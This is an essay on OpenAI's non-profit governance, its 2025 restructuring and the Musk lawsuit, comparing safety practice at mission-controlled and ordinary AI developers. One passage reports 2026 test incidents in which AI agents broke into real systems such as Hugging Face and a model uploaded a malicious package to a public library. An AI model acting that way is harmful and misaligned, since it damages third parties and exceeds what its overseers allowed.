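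Young companies pay in shares because they don't earn enough to pay top researchers in cash, and banks rarely lend to businesses with such uncertain prospects. An employee paid only a salary has some reason to prefer a cautious employer, since she loses her job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds. Shares give her a large part of the gain, and she has little to fear from losing her job if she can find another within a week.

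### The board's attempt to dismiss Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had no shareholders to answer to, and they clearly had the legal power to dismiss him. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft promised them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

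The events at OpenAI fit the Harvard Law Review argument well. Employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors when Altman was dismissed. Investors then began to withdraw from the deal and considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An employee with $3 million of shares at the new price could have lost it all if Altman had not returned and the company had collapsed. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and ran the servers OpenAI depended on.

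At OpenAI, the nondistribution constraint did not separate control from profits. The directors had formal control and no shares, but the employees and Microsoft had shares and could destroy the organisation by leaving, so in practice they had the final say.

Money may still not have been the main reason for the revolt. The board's decision surprised many employees, and the board did little to explain it. Some employees presumably thought that Altman served the mission better than the directors did. Staff at a charity with no shares might also threaten to leave with a popular leader. Checking whether employees with few shares were less willing to sign the threat would reveal little, because almost everyone signed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* admits that it can only speculate about what happened.

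The dispute was also not clearly about safety. The directors had not tried to stop the release of a particular model, and one of them later said that they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. The episode is therefore good evidence that a non-profit board can lose to a united staff who hold shares, but weaker evidence that it would lose a dispute over a safety test. Employees who had quietly disagreed with the board about Altman might have supported it in such a dispute.

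The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if their company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Such awards usually depend on results over three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Somebody would also have to measure safety, which brings back the problem that quality is hard to observe.

Another proposal is a bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. The company could then pay its staff in cash, and shareholders would lose money if it abandoned those goals. But an investor who buys such a bond hoping not to be repaid is close to being a donor, and OpenAI had already found that there were few donors.

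### The restructuring of 2025

In late 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. That December OpenAI announced a plan that would have left its non-profit with shares and charitable projects in areas such as health care and education, but not control of the company. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* opposed the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control.

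The final version took effect on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of shares at that date.

| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them. Not For Private Gain, an open letter from campaigners, found that the Foundation can also halt the release of a model. The campaigners won much of what they had asked for, at least on paper.

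Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of non-profits, objects that the Foundation's directors were supervising themselves. When the deal closed, seven of the eight also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, who could attend the company's board meetings but not vote. OpenAI promised that a second director would give up a company seat within a year. Even then, most of the Foundation's directors would be supervising decisions they had helped to make. Ebrahim also writes that the Foundation gave up nearly three-quarters of its control over the company, but this objection is weaker because it overlooks the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors.

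The deal also changed what the Foundation stands to gain. Its stake was worth more than 900 times what donors had given in cash, and OpenAI says the Foundation will initially commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price is more than ten times as high after 15 years, which would value the company at over $5 trillion. It will get none of these shares if the price rises by less, which gives a charity a reason to prefer fast and risky growth.

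Ebrahim thinks regulators could have got more for the public from OpenAI. When Health Net, a Californian non-profit health insurer, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required 80% of its shares to go to a charitable foundation. The same share of OpenAI would have been worth about $400 billion. But OpenAI had already sold investors a claim on its profits, so a foundation could have received 80% only if many of those investors had given up much of what they had paid for.

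### The missing word "safely"

In its tax filing for 2024, which it submitted after the restructuring, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In its two previous filings, it had promised AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

OpenAI's 2024 filing was the first whose mission statement did not mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that every earlier filing included the word "safely", but the filings quoted in the article show it only for 2022 and 2023. Willison, who compared the filings line by line, also found that OpenAI added the word in 2022. Before then, the mission statement mentioned building "safe AI technology".

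OpenAI says it had adopted the shorter wording by 2019 and that the new words served the same goal. Its announcement that year contains the phrase, but in the same sentence OpenAI said it would pursue the goal "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and the tax filing left that part out.

Ebrahim takes the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit above safety, and expects it to be harder to hold the two boards accountable for safety when their mission doesn't mention it. The restructuring agreement partly addresses this concern, since it requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not money, when they decide about safety. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by Fortune (2026), warns that tax forms are a poor guide to how far OpenAI's work serves its mission. They are also a poor guide to its conduct, since OpenAI broke its promise of computing power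 for its AGI safety team while the word "safely" was still in its filings. The removal of the phrase about financial return is easier to interpret, because a company that had taken billions from investors could no longer truthfully say it.

### What the court decided, and what it didn't

Musk's lawsuit could have settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. Over three weeks in the spring of 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard about OpenAI's founding and the events of 2023.

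On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, though OpenAI's lawyer called the decision one of substance.

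Musk's lawsuit came too late for any harm before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. OpenAI pointed out that he had last donated directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Mission drift is hard to challenge in court because it happens in small steps. A donor who sues at the first step may have little to complain of, but waiting until the change is obvious may mean missing the deadline.

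Musk said he would appeal. The rest of the case was still open, so he first asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary written after 10 August, reports that she had not yet granted the request and he had not filed an appeal. An appeal by his company xAI, which some headlines connect with the verdict, is part of a separate case about trade secrets. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that the judge appointed a mediator in July. Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition are still pending, as are OpenAI's claims against him.

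OpenAI also plans to list its shares, the situation Hart and Zingales had in mind. It filed confidentially in June 2026. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman then ruled out a listing that year and told Fortune it would be unwise to go public given everything happening with safety. The delay may also have had a financial reason. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected.

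If OpenAI were listed, a hostile bidder could not easily take it over while the Foundation appoints the directors, so the kind of drift in the example above is unlikely. But a listing would not weaken the employees' influence. They could sell their shares on any trading day, and would see at once how much a delayed model lowered the value of those shares.

### Developers that stayed non-profit

Several non-profits still build AI models, but none competes at the frontier. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, is one of the best funded. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia announced $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, for its open models. The institute publishes its training data and methods along with its models, so that other researchers can study how the models came to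 behave as they do.

EleutherAI, with a budget of under $3 million, has mostly built small models for research. Its 2023 Pythia series included models with up to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and copies saved at many points along the way. Yoshua Bengio's LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could check the actions of other developers' agents.

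The work of these organisations supports the case for non-profit safety research much more than the case for non-profit frontier development. They also depend on a few donors, and one of the Allen Institute's donors sells chips to the whole industry.

Non-profit developers may be closer to the frontier than you would expect from their budgets. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of Kaplan's upper limit.

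Closing the gap would cost roughly $140 million, about as much as OpenAI's donors gave in cash. One H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 69 million hours. The estimate assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour.

But $140 million would not be enough for a charity to build a frontier model. A developer also has to pay for many experiments before the final training run, and it needs chips to run the model for users. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and the leading companies keep many of theirs secret, so an outsider using the same number of operations would get a worse model. The barrier includes both the price of chips and the pay of the few people who know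 how to use them well.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, could pay for nine training runs of this size by selling 1% of its shares at their 2025 value. It would then be competing with the company that provides its wealth.

### How the companies have behaved

No non-profit develops frontier AI, so the available comparison is between mission-controlled companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and ordinary ones, such as Google and Meta.

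Both mission-controlled companies have delayed work for safety reasons. When OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It therefore lost a launch and several weeks of sales, but remained among the leading developers.

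On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, and other developers are carrying on as before. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's own model harder to steal or misuse. But if the estimate is right, a non-profit of the same size could hardly postpone dangerous capabilities any longer by waiting alone.

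The accidents of 2026 show no clear difference between the forms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

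Customers never see the work of setting up a test correctly, and companies of both kinds got it wrong. Counting the incidents would not show which was more careful, because a developer that runs more security tests has more chances of an accident, and one that searches its records thoroughly will find more of its past accidents.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or worse. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

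The two mission-controlled companies came first and second out of eight. If form had nothing to do with the grades, this would happen by chance once in 28 times. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because three of the other companies are Chinese, work under different laws and publish less in English. Leaving those three out, the chance would be one in ten. The index also gives credit for a company's legal structure, so part of the link between structure and grade comes from how the institute calculates the grade.

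### Why so few cases can't isolate ownership

Even the figure of one in ten depends on treating OpenAI and Anthropic as separate cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought with them much the same worries about AI and some of the same testing habits. The two companies are therefore less independent of each other than two hospitals chosen at random.

The founders of AI developers with a trust or a foundation chose that legal form because they feared a catastrophe. People with that fear are more likely to choose such a form, and would probably also spend more on safety in an ordinary company.

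Comparing a company with its own past avoids the differences between founders, as it did for the hospitals that changed owners, but it works badly for AI developers. OpenAI's critics accused it of rushing tests while investors' profits were still capped, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the cap had gone. Anthropic announced its longest known delay less than two weeks after its listing. More shareholder money is a less likely cause of these delays than two other changes. Models became more dangerous during 2026, and the public and governments were watching more closely by the autumn, after several resignations over safety.

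AI developers also don't keep one legal form long enough for researchers to study its effects. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, and it had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. OpenAI was a pure non-profit for little more than three years, during which it had no product whose safety customers could judge.

The absence of a non-profit at the frontier also biases the comparison. OpenAI took on investors to reach the frontier, and organisations that never did, such as EleutherAI, remained small. A non-profit that turned down investors because it wanted to go slowly would have fallen behind and would not now be counted as a frontier developer. The record would omit both its caution and any harm done by the less careful company that took its place.
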